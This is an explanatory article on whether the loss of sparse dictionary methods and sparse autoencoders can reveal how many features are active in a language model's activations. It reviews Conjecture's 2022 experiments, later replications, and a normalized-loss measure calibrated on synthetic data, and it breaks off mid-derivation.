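# Whether reconstruction loss reveals how many features are active in a neural network

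## Features, sparse codes and the two parts of the loss

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining the numbers inside it. When a language model reads a text, each layer holds a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or a piece of one). A single number in an activation rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. Researchers therefore use sparse dictionary methods to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called the dictionary. They hope that each direction represents one recognisable property of the text.

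Researchers train a dictionary by minimising a loss, a number that grows with the error in the rebuilt activations and, in many methods, with how much of the dictionary is used to rebuild them. If a typical activation is a sum of about twenty properties, a good dictionary should need about twenty directions to rebuild it, and researchers might be able to infer that number from the loss it reaches. This would be useful because nobody can look up how many properties a real network has active at a given moment. But the inference depends on assumptions about how networks store information.

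### Activations as sums of features

The basic assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) made popular. A feature is a property of the input, such as the text being in Arabic script. Under the hypothesis, the network represents each feature by a direction in activation space. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) gives a formal version. At a fixed layer there are m features with vectors f₁, …, f_m, each with d entries, as many as the activation has. An input's activation is close to the sum of the vectors for the features it contains, with each vector multiplied by a non-negative coefficient for the feature's strength. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) illustrates this with the token "Canada", whose activation might be a sum of vectors for "country", "North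 America", "starts with C" and "noun".

A small invented case shows the arithmetic. Let activations have four entries and let the network use five features, with the directions f₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0), f₂ = (0, 1, 0, 0), f₃ = (0, 0, 1, 0), f₄ = (0, 0, 0, 1) and f₅ = (½, ½, ½, ½). All five have length 1. On "Canada", f₁ ("country") is active with strength 2, f₃ ("North America") with strength 1 and f₅ ("starts with C") with strength 1. The activation is

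2·f₁ + 1·f₃ + 1·f₅ = (2.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5).

Someone who sees only the four numbers on the right has to infer which features produced them, and more than one combination fits. The sum 2.5·f₁ + 0.5·f₂ + 1.5·f₃ + 0.5·f₄ gives exactly the same vector with four active features, and 2.25·f₁ + 0.25·f₂ + 1.25·f₃ + 0.25·f₄ + 0.5·f₅ gives it with all five. The true number is three, but the accuracy of the reconstruction cannot show this because all three sums are exact.

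The ambiguity arises because five features share four dimensions. Elhage and colleagues use the term superposition for a network representing more features than its activations have dimensions. Only n directions in an n-dimensional space can be mutually perpendicular, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. In one of their experiments, a small network had to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the trained network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Because the directions overlap, one active feature looks like faint activity in several others. This interference stays low when features are rarely active, since few of them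 are active at the same time.

So far, only theory addresses how far this can go in a language model. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives that, if features are sparse enough, one layer can hold a number of features exponential in its number of neurons, and later layers can still read them easily. That result is about m, the total number of features, while the sparsity hypothesis is about k, the number active on one input. As Deng and colleagues state it, a typical activation needs only k features, with k much smaller than d. Dictionary methods depend on this assumption. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Monosemanticity* that a long list of coefficients can be recovered from a shorter vector only because most of the coefficients are zero, and that even then the exact problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient general method.

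Neither hypothesis is settled. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week on a circle, and several models represent numbers for addition on a spiral. The weak version is hard to refute, and much of the literature assumes it to justify tools such as sparse dictionaries. Circular features complicate counting because a dictionary of single directions may need several of them to cover a circle that a person would call one feature.

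Results also depend on which features researchers look for. Lee and colleagues cite the case of a network trained on the board game Othello, in which linear probes (simple classifiers that look for one direction) distinguished black stones from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but "my" stones from "yours" with 99%. Any vagueness in the definition of a feature also makes a count of active features vague. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, or any property for which a large enough network would reliably have a dedicated neuron. They used the third but did not insist on it.

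### The sparse coding objective

Suppose a researcher has collected n activations as the columns of a matrix X. The task is to find a matrix Φ, whose columns are the dictionary's directions, and a matrix α of coefficients, so that Φα comes close to X while most entries of α are zero. Deng and colleagues minimise

L(Φ, α) = (1/n) · ( ‖X − Φα‖² + λ‖α‖₁ ),

which they call the sparse coding objective. The expression ‖X − Φα‖² is the squared distance between the activations and their rebuilt versions; divided by n, it is the reconstruction loss. The L1 norm ‖α‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and λ is a price per unit of coefficient that the researcher chooses. A high λ buys sparser codes at the expense of accuracy.

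The aim is to minimize the number of non-zero coefficients, called the L0 norm. This number changes only in whole-number jumps and is flat in between, so its gradient can't guide training. The L1 norm, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, is a continuous substitute, and it works in the invented example. The three perfect codes for (2.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5) have coefficient sums of 4, 5 and 4.5, and the smallest sum belongs to the true code, which has three active features. Since all three codes reconstruct the input perfectly, only the L1 penalty distinguishes them.

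Doubling the length of every direction and halving every coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty. To prevent this, researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1.

### Sparse autoencoders and their ways of setting sparsity

Classical sparse coding searches for the best coefficients separately for each activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces that search with a small network. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a simple nonlinear function to get the coefficients. Its decoder multiplies each of the dictionary's directions by its coefficient and adds up the results. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a 512-neuron layer of a one-layer language model, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. They chose this weaker method partly because they were concerned that a more powerful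 search could recover features that the language model itself cannot use.

We follow Chanin and Garriga-Alonso in calling a learned direction together with its coefficient a latent, and in reserving "feature" for what the network actually represents. A latent may match one feature, mix several, or match none.

SAEs differ mainly in how they keep most latents at zero. The original type uses the ReLU function, which turns negative encoder outputs into zero, and adds the L1 penalty to the loss. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the k largest encoder outputs on each input, sets the others to zero and is trained to reconstruct the input.

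A fixed k gives every token the same number of active latents, regardless of its complexity. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead keep the largest n·k outputs across a batch of n inputs, so that k holds only on average. Their SAEs had a single active latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The marker that opens a text, which carries little information, activated few. After training, one global threshold replaces the batch rule, so that the code for one input no longer depends on the other inputs in its batch.

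*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) presents the JumpReLU SAE, which learns a separate threshold for each latent. It sets encoder outputs below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. Its loss directly penalises the number of active latents. For a single input, a small change in the threshold usually leaves that number the same, but the average over many inputs does change. The method estimates the slope of this average from inputs whose encoder output is close to the threshold.

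| SAE type | Main terms of the training loss | What determines L0 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | squared error + λ × sum of coefficients | λ, indirectly |
| TopK | squared error | the researcher's k, exactly, on every input |
| BatchTopK | squared error | the researcher's k, on average over a batch |
| JumpReLU | squared error + λ × number of active latents | λ, through the learned thresholds |

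TopK and BatchTopK training also includes a small auxiliary term to revive latents that have stopped firing.

### Why an L1 penalty shrinks coefficients

Take a single feature with a direction of length 1 and a true strength of 2, and let the dictionary contain exactly that direction. If the code gives it the coefficient a, the squared error is (2 − a)² and, with λ = 1, the penalty is a. The objective is

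(2 − a)² + a,

and its slope, −2(2 − a) + 1, is zero at a = 1.5. At that point the objective equals 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75. The honest answer, a = 2, has no error at all and still costs 2. So the minimum lies a quarter below the true strength even though the dictionary is perfect. For a general strength s the best coefficient is s − λ/2, and where s is smaller than λ/2 it is zero.

An L0 penalty instead adds 1 to the loss for an active latent of any size, so the only candidates for the best coefficient are 2, with a loss of 1, and zero, with a loss of 4. The penalty doesn't shrink active coefficients, but a feature with s² below λ still gets a coefficient of zero.

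Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived the same constant subtraction and looked for it in Pythia-70m, a small open language model. In every layer but the last, the rebuilt activations averaged less than 90% of the length of the originals. When they retrained the decoder and a scaling factor without the penalty, the size of the correction also depended strongly on how often a latent fired, which the single-feature formula leaves out. Statisticians have known the basic effect for much longer. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces it to Tibshirani's 1996 work on L1 penalties in regression.

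A more direct test is to freeze the choice of active latents and re-fit only their coefficients. Gao and colleagues proposed this test, and *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeats it. For an SAE with an L1 penalty, re-fitting closed 91% of the reconstruction gap and raised the coefficients by nearly a quarter on average. It left the average coefficient of a TopK SAE unchanged.

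Losing weak features is worse for counting than shrinkage, because a feature that falls below λ/2 disappears from the count. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, reduced the bias by using one part of the encoder to select the active latents and another to estimate their size, with the L1 penalty only on the first part. Cui, Zhang and colleagues, in their theoretical analysis *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the standard design generally fails to recover the true features, which shrink or vanish unless they are extremely sparse.

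### Reconstruction loss, full objective and L0

People discussing "the loss" can easily confuse the reconstruction loss, the full objective with its penalty, and L0, the average number of latents active per input. The "Canada" activation, which has three truly active features, shows how these differ. The table gives the best code for it under the correct dictionary, which has all five directions, and under a wrong one that lacks f₅.

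| Dictionary | λ | Reconstruction loss | Full objective | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Correct | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.395 | 3 |
| Without f₅ | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Without f₅ | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 4 |

The objective changes almost ninefold with λ while the number of features in the data stays the same. It also depends on units. Doubling every entry of the activation would raise the 3.5 in the top row to 7.5. The raw value of the objective therefore doesn't give the number of features. Still, the correct dictionary reaches the lower objective at either value of λ, which makes the idea of reading the loss plausible. The number of active latents matches the number of active features only when the dictionary is correct. With f₅ missing, it is too low or too high, depending on λ.

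Reconstruction loss alone is even less informative on real activations. Gao and colleagues found on GPT-4 that the loss falls smoothly as either k or the dictionary size grows, so the same loss can occur at many different values of L0. In the extreme case they describe, an infinitely large dictionary could give every possible activation its own direction and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active latent, without finding any structure. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to guide them that would combine penalties for the code's description length and the remaining error. They abandoned it because it did not track sparsity, and SAEs with hundreds of active latents and low error could score better than sparser ones with higher error.

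L0 is a property of a trained dictionary. In a TopK SAE, it is the k that the researcher sets. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use "true L0" for the corresponding property of the data, the average number of real features active per input. They can state it for synthetic data because they generate the data themselves. For example, with five features, each active on 40% of inputs, the true L0 is 2. Nobody has a list of the real features for a language model, so nobody can observe the true L0 directly. It is an open question whether any loss value can reveal it, perhaps one corrected for λ and for scale like the normalized loss that Deng and colleagues propose.

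## The 2022 comparison of toy data with a small transformer

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the company Conjecture, made the first attempt to find a pattern in the loss that appears when a dictionary is correct. They trained SAEs on artificial activations built from known features and looked for patterns that appeared only when an SAE had found those features. They then searched for the same patterns in SAEs trained on a small language model. They present the results as incomplete in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*.

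### Toy data with a known answer

The toy activations had 256 dimensions. The team drew 512 feature directions at random and made an average of five features active per input, so the true L0 was 5. Each active feature had a strength drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1.

In real text, some features are common and others rare, and some tend to occur together. To imitate this, the team drew a sample from a correlated normal distribution and turned its entries into 512 probabilities, one for each feature. It made the probabilities decay exponentially down the list, rescaled them to keep an average of five features active, and then switched each feature on at random with its own probability. A reader commented under the report that this procedure correlates the probabilities but not the firing, because once the probabilities are known, seeing one feature active gives no information about another.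 The team agreed. The toy data therefore did not really test what an SAE does with features that fire together.

The SAEs were of the ReLU type with an L1 penalty, and their loss was

(1/h)·‖x − Dc‖² + (α/J)·‖c‖₁,

where x is an activation with h entries, D a dictionary with J latents, c the coefficients and α the L1 weight. Multiplying by h gives the sparse coding objective of the previous section for a single input, with λ = αh/J. The price of a coefficient therefore falls as the dictionary grows, which caused trouble later.

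To score feature recovery, the team found each true feature's highest cosine similarity to any learned direction, then averaged these values. If the highest similarities for three features are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.62, the score is 0.85. A perfect dictionary scores 1 whatever the order of its latents.

With 512 latents, recovery was good for α between about 0.03 and 0.3. Dictionaries with up to eight times as many latents as features also recovered nearly all the features, although the larger ones needed a higher α. This pleasantly surprised the team, who had half expected SAEs to reconstruct well while missing the true features.

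Good recovery of the features still doesn't guarantee an exact count of the active ones. At α = 0.3 and 512 latents, λ is 0.15. By the single-feature formula, L1 shrinkage removes any feature weaker than 0.075, which is about 7.5% of active features because strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Ignoring interference between features, an SAE with a perfect dictionary would have roughly 4.6 latents active on average instead of 5.

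### Loss stickiness

It was not possible to identify the good range of α from the level of the reconstruction loss, because SAEs with too low an α reached a low loss but recovered the features poorly. As in the "Canada" example, many codes fit, and a weak penalty hardly favours the true one.

The team therefore trained a series of SAEs with a fixed dictionary size and increasing α, and plotted the two terms of the loss separately on a log scale. The reconstruction loss stayed roughly constant over a range of α, then jumped at higher values. The L1 term also had a flat stretch, before it fell to zero at values of α so high that no latent fired. Feature recovery was high where the two flat stretches overlapped. The team named this pattern "loss stickiness".

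A plausible reason for the pattern is that once an SAE has found the true features, no sparser code gives nearly as good a reconstruction. Raising the sparsity penalty somewhat then changes little, until the penalty on a feature outweighs what it contributes to the reconstruction and the SAE starts to drop whole features. When the dictionary is too small, any extra sparsity damages the reconstruction, and the team found no sticky region in that case.

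When the team varied dictionary size and α together, they standardised the logarithms of the two terms (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation) and added them. Peaks on a map of this sum marked the sticky regions. The team acknowledged that the right dictionary size was harder to read from the map than the right α. When one reader called the plot "cursed", the team replied that it was probably better to look at each term separately.

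Researchers can use stickiness to choose settings, but not to convert a loss value into a number of features. To find the number active per input, they would still have to take an SAE from the flat region and count its active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later found a related effect on toy data, where the L0 of JumpReLU SAEs stays close to the true L0 over a wide range of λ.

### Dead latents and agreement between dictionaries

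The team wanted several signals to check against each other and proposed two that do not use the loss. Both concern the total number of features, not the number active at once.

A dead latent is one that no input activates, and the team counted a latent as dead if it had stayed at zero for the last 500 batches of 256 inputs (128,000 inputs). On the toy data, dead latents almost never appeared while the dictionary had no more latents than there were features. They appeared when the dictionary or α became too large. The largest dictionary with no dead latents had exactly 512 latents, and the highest α at which it had none was 0.177, well inside the good range. So one could enlarge a dictionary until dead latents appear and take its size at that point as the number of features.

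The agreement signal assumes that there is only one correct set of features for SAEs to learn, but many incorrect ones. To measure agreement, a researcher trains two SAEs from different random starting points and scores how well each latent of the smaller matches its nearest counterpart in the larger. If both have the right size, both should contain the true features and agree almost perfectly. If only the larger has too many latents, it should still contain the true features, so agreement should stay high. If the smaller has too few, it may blend features, and agreement should fall. If both have too many, agreement should fall somewhat because the surplus latents have no reason to match. The score should therefore peak where the smaller SAE has the right size.

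The team reported that it did, but its plot supports this only loosely. Agreement was very high for some dictionaries that were too small, and the highest-scoring one seems to have had half the right number of latents. A small dictionary may learn the most frequent features correctly instead of blending them. All its latents would then have good matches in any larger dictionary.

### The six-layer transformer

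The team then trained a transformer with six layers and 31 million parameters on Wikipedia text, and trained SAEs on its MLP activations, which had 1,024 entries each. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The largest dictionaries had 102,400 latents.

None of the three signals behaved as it had on the toy data. No dead latents appeared, even in the largest dictionaries. The combined loss dropped sharply at around 1,024 latents and had a flat region at around 32,000, but no clear peaks. Agreement between dictionaries never exceeded about 0.4, and there was a faint ridge of higher values that might have continued beyond the largest size.

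The sharp drop at 1,024 is weak evidence about features because the activation also has 1,024 entries. A dictionary with one direction per neuron can rebuild almost any activation without capturing its structure. A researcher from Anthropic commented under the report that his team had also found clear bends in the loss on synthetic data but none so far on real data.

The team based its best-known number on the absence of dead latents. If latents start to die once a dictionary has more of them than there are features, and none had died at 102,400, then the model had more than 100,000 features. The report divided this by the 256 dimensions of the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer, to get over 400 features per dimension. Dividing by the 1,024 entries of the MLP activations instead would give 100. The team called the evidence "very weak, tentative" and noted that latents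 might be staying alive for some other reason, such as noise.

Conjecture listed seven possible reasons for the mismatch. Two of them concern the SAEs:

- The dictionaries may have been too small.
- The latents may not have settled by the end of training, even though the losses nearly had.

The other five concern differences between the toy data and real activations:

- A real feature may be a spread of directions and not a single one.
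- Real activations may contain noise that no dictionary can remove.
- The toy features had positive and negative entries, while MLP activations are mostly positive.
- The toy data had only twice as many features as dimensions.
- The toy data may have had the wrong statistics, for example too little variation in how often features occur.

Readers added that the toy features all had the same range of strengths, which nobody had reason to expect of a real network. One also suggested applying the signals to data that clearly lack a large set of features, such as a mixture of a dozen Gaussian clusters, to see whether they would still indicate many features. The team had not run this control, and without it even a good match between the two sets of plots would have been hard to interpret.

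### Sharkey's regrets and the follow-up

In a later comment on the report, Sharkey said he was reasonably happy with it because two other projects had gone on to use SAEs productively, but he had several regrets. He strongly suspected that the language model SAEs were undertrained. He called it "pretty silly" to have divided the L1 term by the number of latents, since a larger dictionary needs more penalty when the number of features in the data stays the same. He also regretted publishing a specific number of features, because many people had read too much into it despite the caveats.

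The division by dictionary size may directly affect that number. With 102,400 latents and 1,024 entries, λ is α/100, while in the basic toy setting it is α/2. At the same α, the penalty on a coefficient in the large dictionary was a fiftieth as large, so it did much less to switch off surplus latents. Unless the team raised α far enough to compensate, the absence of dead latents is weak evidence that every latent had a feature to represent.

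On 30 April 2023 the team published *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, based on work from January and February. The new language model had only 16 residual dimensions and MLP activations of 64 entries, and its plots looked much more like those for toy data. The team attributed the earlier mismatch to severely undertrained SAEs. "Very, very tentatively", it put the number of features in the third layer at between 512 and 1,024, or 8 to 16 per MLP entry. It estimated that about 600 of them were easy to label, including one for the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr".

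That diagnosis is plausible, but the update did not test it separately from other changes. *Minor sparse coding update*, the accompanying slides by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, shows that the toy data had changed too. The data now had eight times as many features as dimensions, and the feature frequencies followed a power law. A smaller model, more realistic toy data and better training could each have brought the plots closer together.

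The slides also mark loss stickiness as "deprecated". When asked why, the team said that it had no theoretical reason, but that it had combined the two terms poorly and that stickiness had been the worst of the three signals at distinguishing full from partial recovery. The team expected to return to the losses in some other form.

### Later evidence on the three signals

Two replications followed in June 2023. Logan Riggs and a co-author repeated the toy experiments in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* and released their code. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* extended the work to a model with 32 residual dimensions. Diagonal lines in the original plots had seemed to show that larger dictionaries need a larger α. The second replication attributed these lines to the division by dictionary size. Without that division, one L1 weight suited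 a broad range of dictionary sizes.

In the second replication, the similarity scores fell into two groups, which explains how average agreement could be low without the dictionaries being worthless. Some latents had near-perfect matches in larger dictionaries, while the rest matched no better than random directions. As dictionaries grew, the number of matched latents rose, but the number of unmatched ones rose faster, which lowered the average. Further training raised agreement, but so slowly that full convergence was doubtful, so the evidence for the undertraining explanation is mixed.

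The clean peak has not reappeared in larger models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B. The SAEs differed only in their random starting point, yet they shared only 30% of their latents. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that the shared proportion falls from 91.8% at 512 latents to 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768, though the widest SAEs also had twice as many active latents.

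However, disagreement does not necessarily mean that a dictionary is the wrong size. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the latents that reappear across training runs account for most of the reconstruction. Many of the others reflect a low-dimensional subspace that every run recovers but splits into different directions. They showed in a synthetic model that SAEs can recover such a subspace without determining its individual directions. The 2022 argument for agreement fails for such features because more than one dictionary can be correct.

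Dead latents have turned out to depend heavily on the geometry of the activations. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained identical SAEs on different models and got almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on the protein model AlphaFold3. The cause was a large constant offset in the activations. A latent whose encoder direction points away from the average activation μ starts with a negative output on every input, so it never fires and receives no gradient. For ReLU, they derived the expected share of latents dead at the start of training as

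Φ(−C/γ), with γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ measures the variation between tokens, and C is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 inputs. The number of features does not enter the formula. At γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, it gives 39%, and TopK selection kills more. Subtracting the average activation before training cut the initial death rate on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%.

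Even on synthetic data, latents can die for reasons other than a surplus of latents. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports more dead latents in BatchTopK SAEs when L0 is set low. Those latents still fired occasionally, which the paper interprets as a sign that training had settled into a poor solution.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) described the right number of features as still "non-obvious" despite Conjecture's heuristics. It proposed looking for a sign of this number by plotting the reconstruction error against the information needed to describe the dictionary and the codes. A larger dictionary takes more information to describe, but it may allow sparser codes that take less. On synthetic data in 32 dimensions, the curve turned back on itself, or "bounced", when the dictionary had the true number of latents. Anthropic's researchers had not yet found such a bounce in real activations.

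## The normalized loss and its calibration on synthetic data

Conjecture's signals and Anthropic's bounce could at best help a researcher choose a dictionary. In October 2023, Mingyang Deng of MIT, Lucas Tao of Stanford and Joe Benton of Oxford tried to estimate the number of features active on a typical input from the loss itself. They rescaled the loss so that it should be close to k on data with k active features, then tested it on synthetic activations where they knew the number of active features. They presented the work as a spotlight paper at a NeurIPS workshop on socially responsible language modelling.

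They also wanted to test the linearity and sparsity hypotheses. Earlier studies had judged dictionaries by how easily people could describe the inputs on which a latent fires. Those inputs may be easy to describe even if most activations are not sums of a few features, so these judgements are weak evidence about the hypotheses. A good measure would be low for data that are sums of a few features and high for data that are not.

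### Four candidate measures

Deng and colleagues set three requirements for a measure of how many features are active. Multiplying all activations by the same factor should not change it. It should be continuous, changing only slightly when the activations change slightly, because real activations are unlikely to be exact sums of features. Ideally, it should also be intuitive, giving about k for data with an average of k fully active features. They compared four measures.

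| Measure | Definition | Requirement it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero entries | average number of non-zero coefficients per input | continuity |
| Final loss | sparse coding objective at the end of training | scale invariance, and its value is not a count |
| Average coefficient norm | average sum of coefficients ÷ average largest coefficient | none on paper, but it ignores reconstruction error |
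| Normalized loss | sparse coding objective ÷ (λ × average largest coefficient) | scale invariance, unless λ scales with the data |

Counting non-zero entries gives a coefficient of 0.001 the same weight as a coefficient of 1. Signal processing researchers have long objected to this. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, called the plain count "completely inappropriate" in the presence of noise. Counting only coefficients above some threshold helps, but then the result depends on the threshold.

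The average coefficient norm instead weights each feature by its strength. For the "Canada" activation, with true strengths of 2, 1 and 1, it is 4/2 = 2, although three features are active. The general version raises every coefficient to a power p before adding. As p approaches zero, it becomes a plain count of the active features, and at p = 2 a half-strength feature counts as a quarter. Deng and colleagues mostly used p = 1.

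They believed this measure and the normalized loss to be new. For a single input, however, Lopes (2015), in *Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*, had already placed the ratio of the coefficient sum to the largest coefficient at one end of a family of measures of the "effective" number of entries in a vector. Ecologists use the same family to count the effective number of species in a community. Lopes showed that rescaling a vector changes none of these measures and that none exceeds the number of non-zero entries. All of them except that number are continuous for non-zero vectors.

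For a whole dataset, the average coefficient norm divides the average sum of feature strengths by the average largest strength, so inputs with strong features dominate it. Suppose one input has ten features of strength 0.1 and another has a single feature of strength 1. Their weighted counts are 10 and 1, which average 5.5, but the average coefficient norm is 1 divided by 0.55, or about 1.8.

Hurley and Rickard preferred a different measure, the Gini index, which economists use for inequality. Of the fifteen measures they compared, only this one met all six of their criteria. But one criterion requires that joining a vector to a copy of itself leave the measure unchanged. This doubles the number of active entries, so a measure that meets the criterion cannot count them.

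### The alternating algorithm

To compute any of the four measures, a researcher first needs a dictionary and coefficients. Deng and colleagues did not train an SAE. Their algorithm alternates between improving the dictionary and recomputing the coefficients. For the dictionary, it holds the coefficients fixed and takes several steps of stochastic gradient descent. For the coefficients, it holds the dictionary fixed and treats each activation as follows:

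1. Find the direction that has the largest dot product with the activation.
2. Give that direction a coefficient equal to the dot product minus λ/2.
3. If the coefficient is positive, subtract the direction times its coefficient from the activation, and repeat from step 1 with the remainder.
4. If it is zero or negative, stop and set all the remaining coefficients to zero.

Step 2 includes the L1 shrinkage that *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* later derived for SAEs. The algorithm draws new activations in each round when they are available.

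This procedure is modeled on the one in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* by Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), who learned a single dictionary for all layers of the language model BERT. They used FISTA, a standard method that approaches the exact minimum for a given dictionary, to compute all coefficients of an activation together. The greedy steps don't guarantee this, because they never revise a coefficient after setting it.

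The "Canada" activation (2.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5) shows how much this can matter. Let λ be 0.2 and let the dictionary hold the correct five directions. Then f₁ and f₅ tie for the largest dot product, at 2.5. If the procedure takes f₁, it assigns a coefficient of 2.4 and is left with (0.1, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5). It goes on to give f₃ 1.4, f₅ 0.5, and f₂ and f₄ 0.15 each, so that all five latents are active. If it takes f₅ first, it stops after three latents, which are the right three, but their strengths are badly wrong. The table compares these codes with the exact minimum. Its last row gives the best code under the wrong dictionary, which lacks f₅. (The example does not come from the paper.)

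| Code | Coefficients of f₁ to f₅ | Non-zero entries | Average coefficient norm | Normalized loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum | 1.9, 0, 0.9, 0, 1 | 3 | 2.00 | 2.05 |
| Greedy, f₁ first | 2.4, 0.15, 1.4, 0.15, 0.5 | 5 | 1.92 | 2.05 |
| Greedy, f₅ first | 1.2, 0, 0.2, 0, 2.4 | 3 | 1.58 | 3.67 |
| Exact minimum without f₅ | 2.4, 0.4, 1.4, 0.4, – | 4 | 1.92 | 2.00 |

Even the smallest change to the activation would break the tie either way, so with greedy coding even the normalized loss can jump. The example exaggerates the problem, because f₅ has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with every other direction, while two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.06.

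### Setting λ to a tenth of the largest coefficient

Deng and colleagues found that the best λ was about 10% of the largest coefficient, though they did not say what "best" meant. Since the largest coefficient is only known after coding, they guessed a λ, ran the procedure, reset λ to a tenth of the largest resulting coefficient, and repeated this until λ settled, usually within a couple of rounds.

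A simple case shows why λ converges quickly. When features have strength 1 and do not overlap, the largest coefficient is 1 − λ/2, and each round divides the error in λ by 20. A poor first guess of λ = 1 gives a largest coefficient of 0.5, so the next λ is 0.05. The following values are 0.0975 and 0.0951, and the final one is 0.0952.

Earlier work had fixed λ by hand. *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (2019), for example, tried values between 0.3 and 1 and chose 0.5. That is reasonable for one set of word vectors, but the same λ would have different effects in models whose activations differ in size.

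Lopes had worried that estimates of sparsity may be circular, because methods that recover a sparse code usually need to know in advance how sparse it is. Counting the entries of the result may then only return the assumption. The adaptive rule also partly addresses this worry, since it doesn't use an expected number of features. However, it still affects what counts as a feature. If features do not overlap, any feature weaker than 5% of the average largest coefficient disappears from the code.

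### What the normalized loss contains

Deng and colleagues observed that if the reconstruction is perfect, the objective is λ times the coefficient sum, and the normalized loss equals the average coefficient norm. They did not work out the normalized loss for an imperfect reconstruction. Reconstructions are normally imperfect because the L1 penalty shrinks coefficients. The derivations from here to the end of the discussion of scale are not theirs, but use only the paper's definitions.

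Write R for the reconstruction loss, S for the average coefficient sum and M for the average largest coefficient. The objective is R + λS, so

normalized loss = (R + λS) / (λM) = S/M + R/(λM).

With λ = M/10 this becomes

normalized loss = S/M + 10·R/M².

The number is therefore the weighted count plus ten times the squared error, measured in units of the squared largest coefficient.

Now let every input have k features of equal strength s, at right angles to one another, and let the dictionary contain exactly these directions. Each coefficient is s − λ/2. All coefficients are equal, so M is also s − λ/2, and the weighted count S/M is exactly k. The code misses λ/2 = 0.05M of each feature, so the squared error is k·(0.05M)² = 0.0025·k·M². Multiplying by ten and dividing by M² gives 0.025k. The total is

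normalized loss = k + 0.025k = 1.025k.

For 20 such features it is 20.5. In this ideal case the formula can be inverted, and the shrinkage costs only 2.5%.

Missed features have a much larger effect. If the dictionary lacks a direction for a feature of strength M, and no other direction overlaps with it, the whole feature ends up in the error and adds 10 to the normalized loss, compared with about 1 if the dictionary had contained it. The normalized loss is therefore low only when the code is both sparse and accurate. The average coefficient norm, by contrast, falls when a code drops weak features, and it doesn't measure the damage to the reconstruction. This may be why Deng and colleagues found the normalized loss more stable across settings and preferred it for language models.

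The factor of ten comes from setting λ to a tenth of M, a compromise between limiting the effect of noise and keeping weak features. If λ were 5% of M, the factor would be 20 and noise would count twice as much. If λ were half of M, the factor would be 2 and the ideal reading 1.125k, but features weaker than a quarter of M would vanish.

Dividing by M can give a worse dictionary a lower normalized loss, as in the last row of the "Canada" table. The dictionary without f₅ has the higher sparse coding objective, 0.96 against 0.78, but the lower normalized loss, 2.00 against 2.05. Without f₅, the top coefficient has to be larger to make up for the missing direction, and the normalized loss divides by that coefficient. A researcher should therefore choose a dictionary by its objective, and only then use the normalized loss to estimate how many features are active.

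### Why scale invariance depends on λ

Deng and colleagues divided by the largest coefficient to restore invariance to scale. The division achieves this only if λ changes along with the data. Suppose someone multiplies every activation by c and keeps λ fixed. Writing the new coefficients as cα, the sum that the procedure minimises is

‖cX − Φcα‖² + λ‖cα‖₁ = c²·( ‖X − Φα‖² + (λ/c)‖α‖₁ ).

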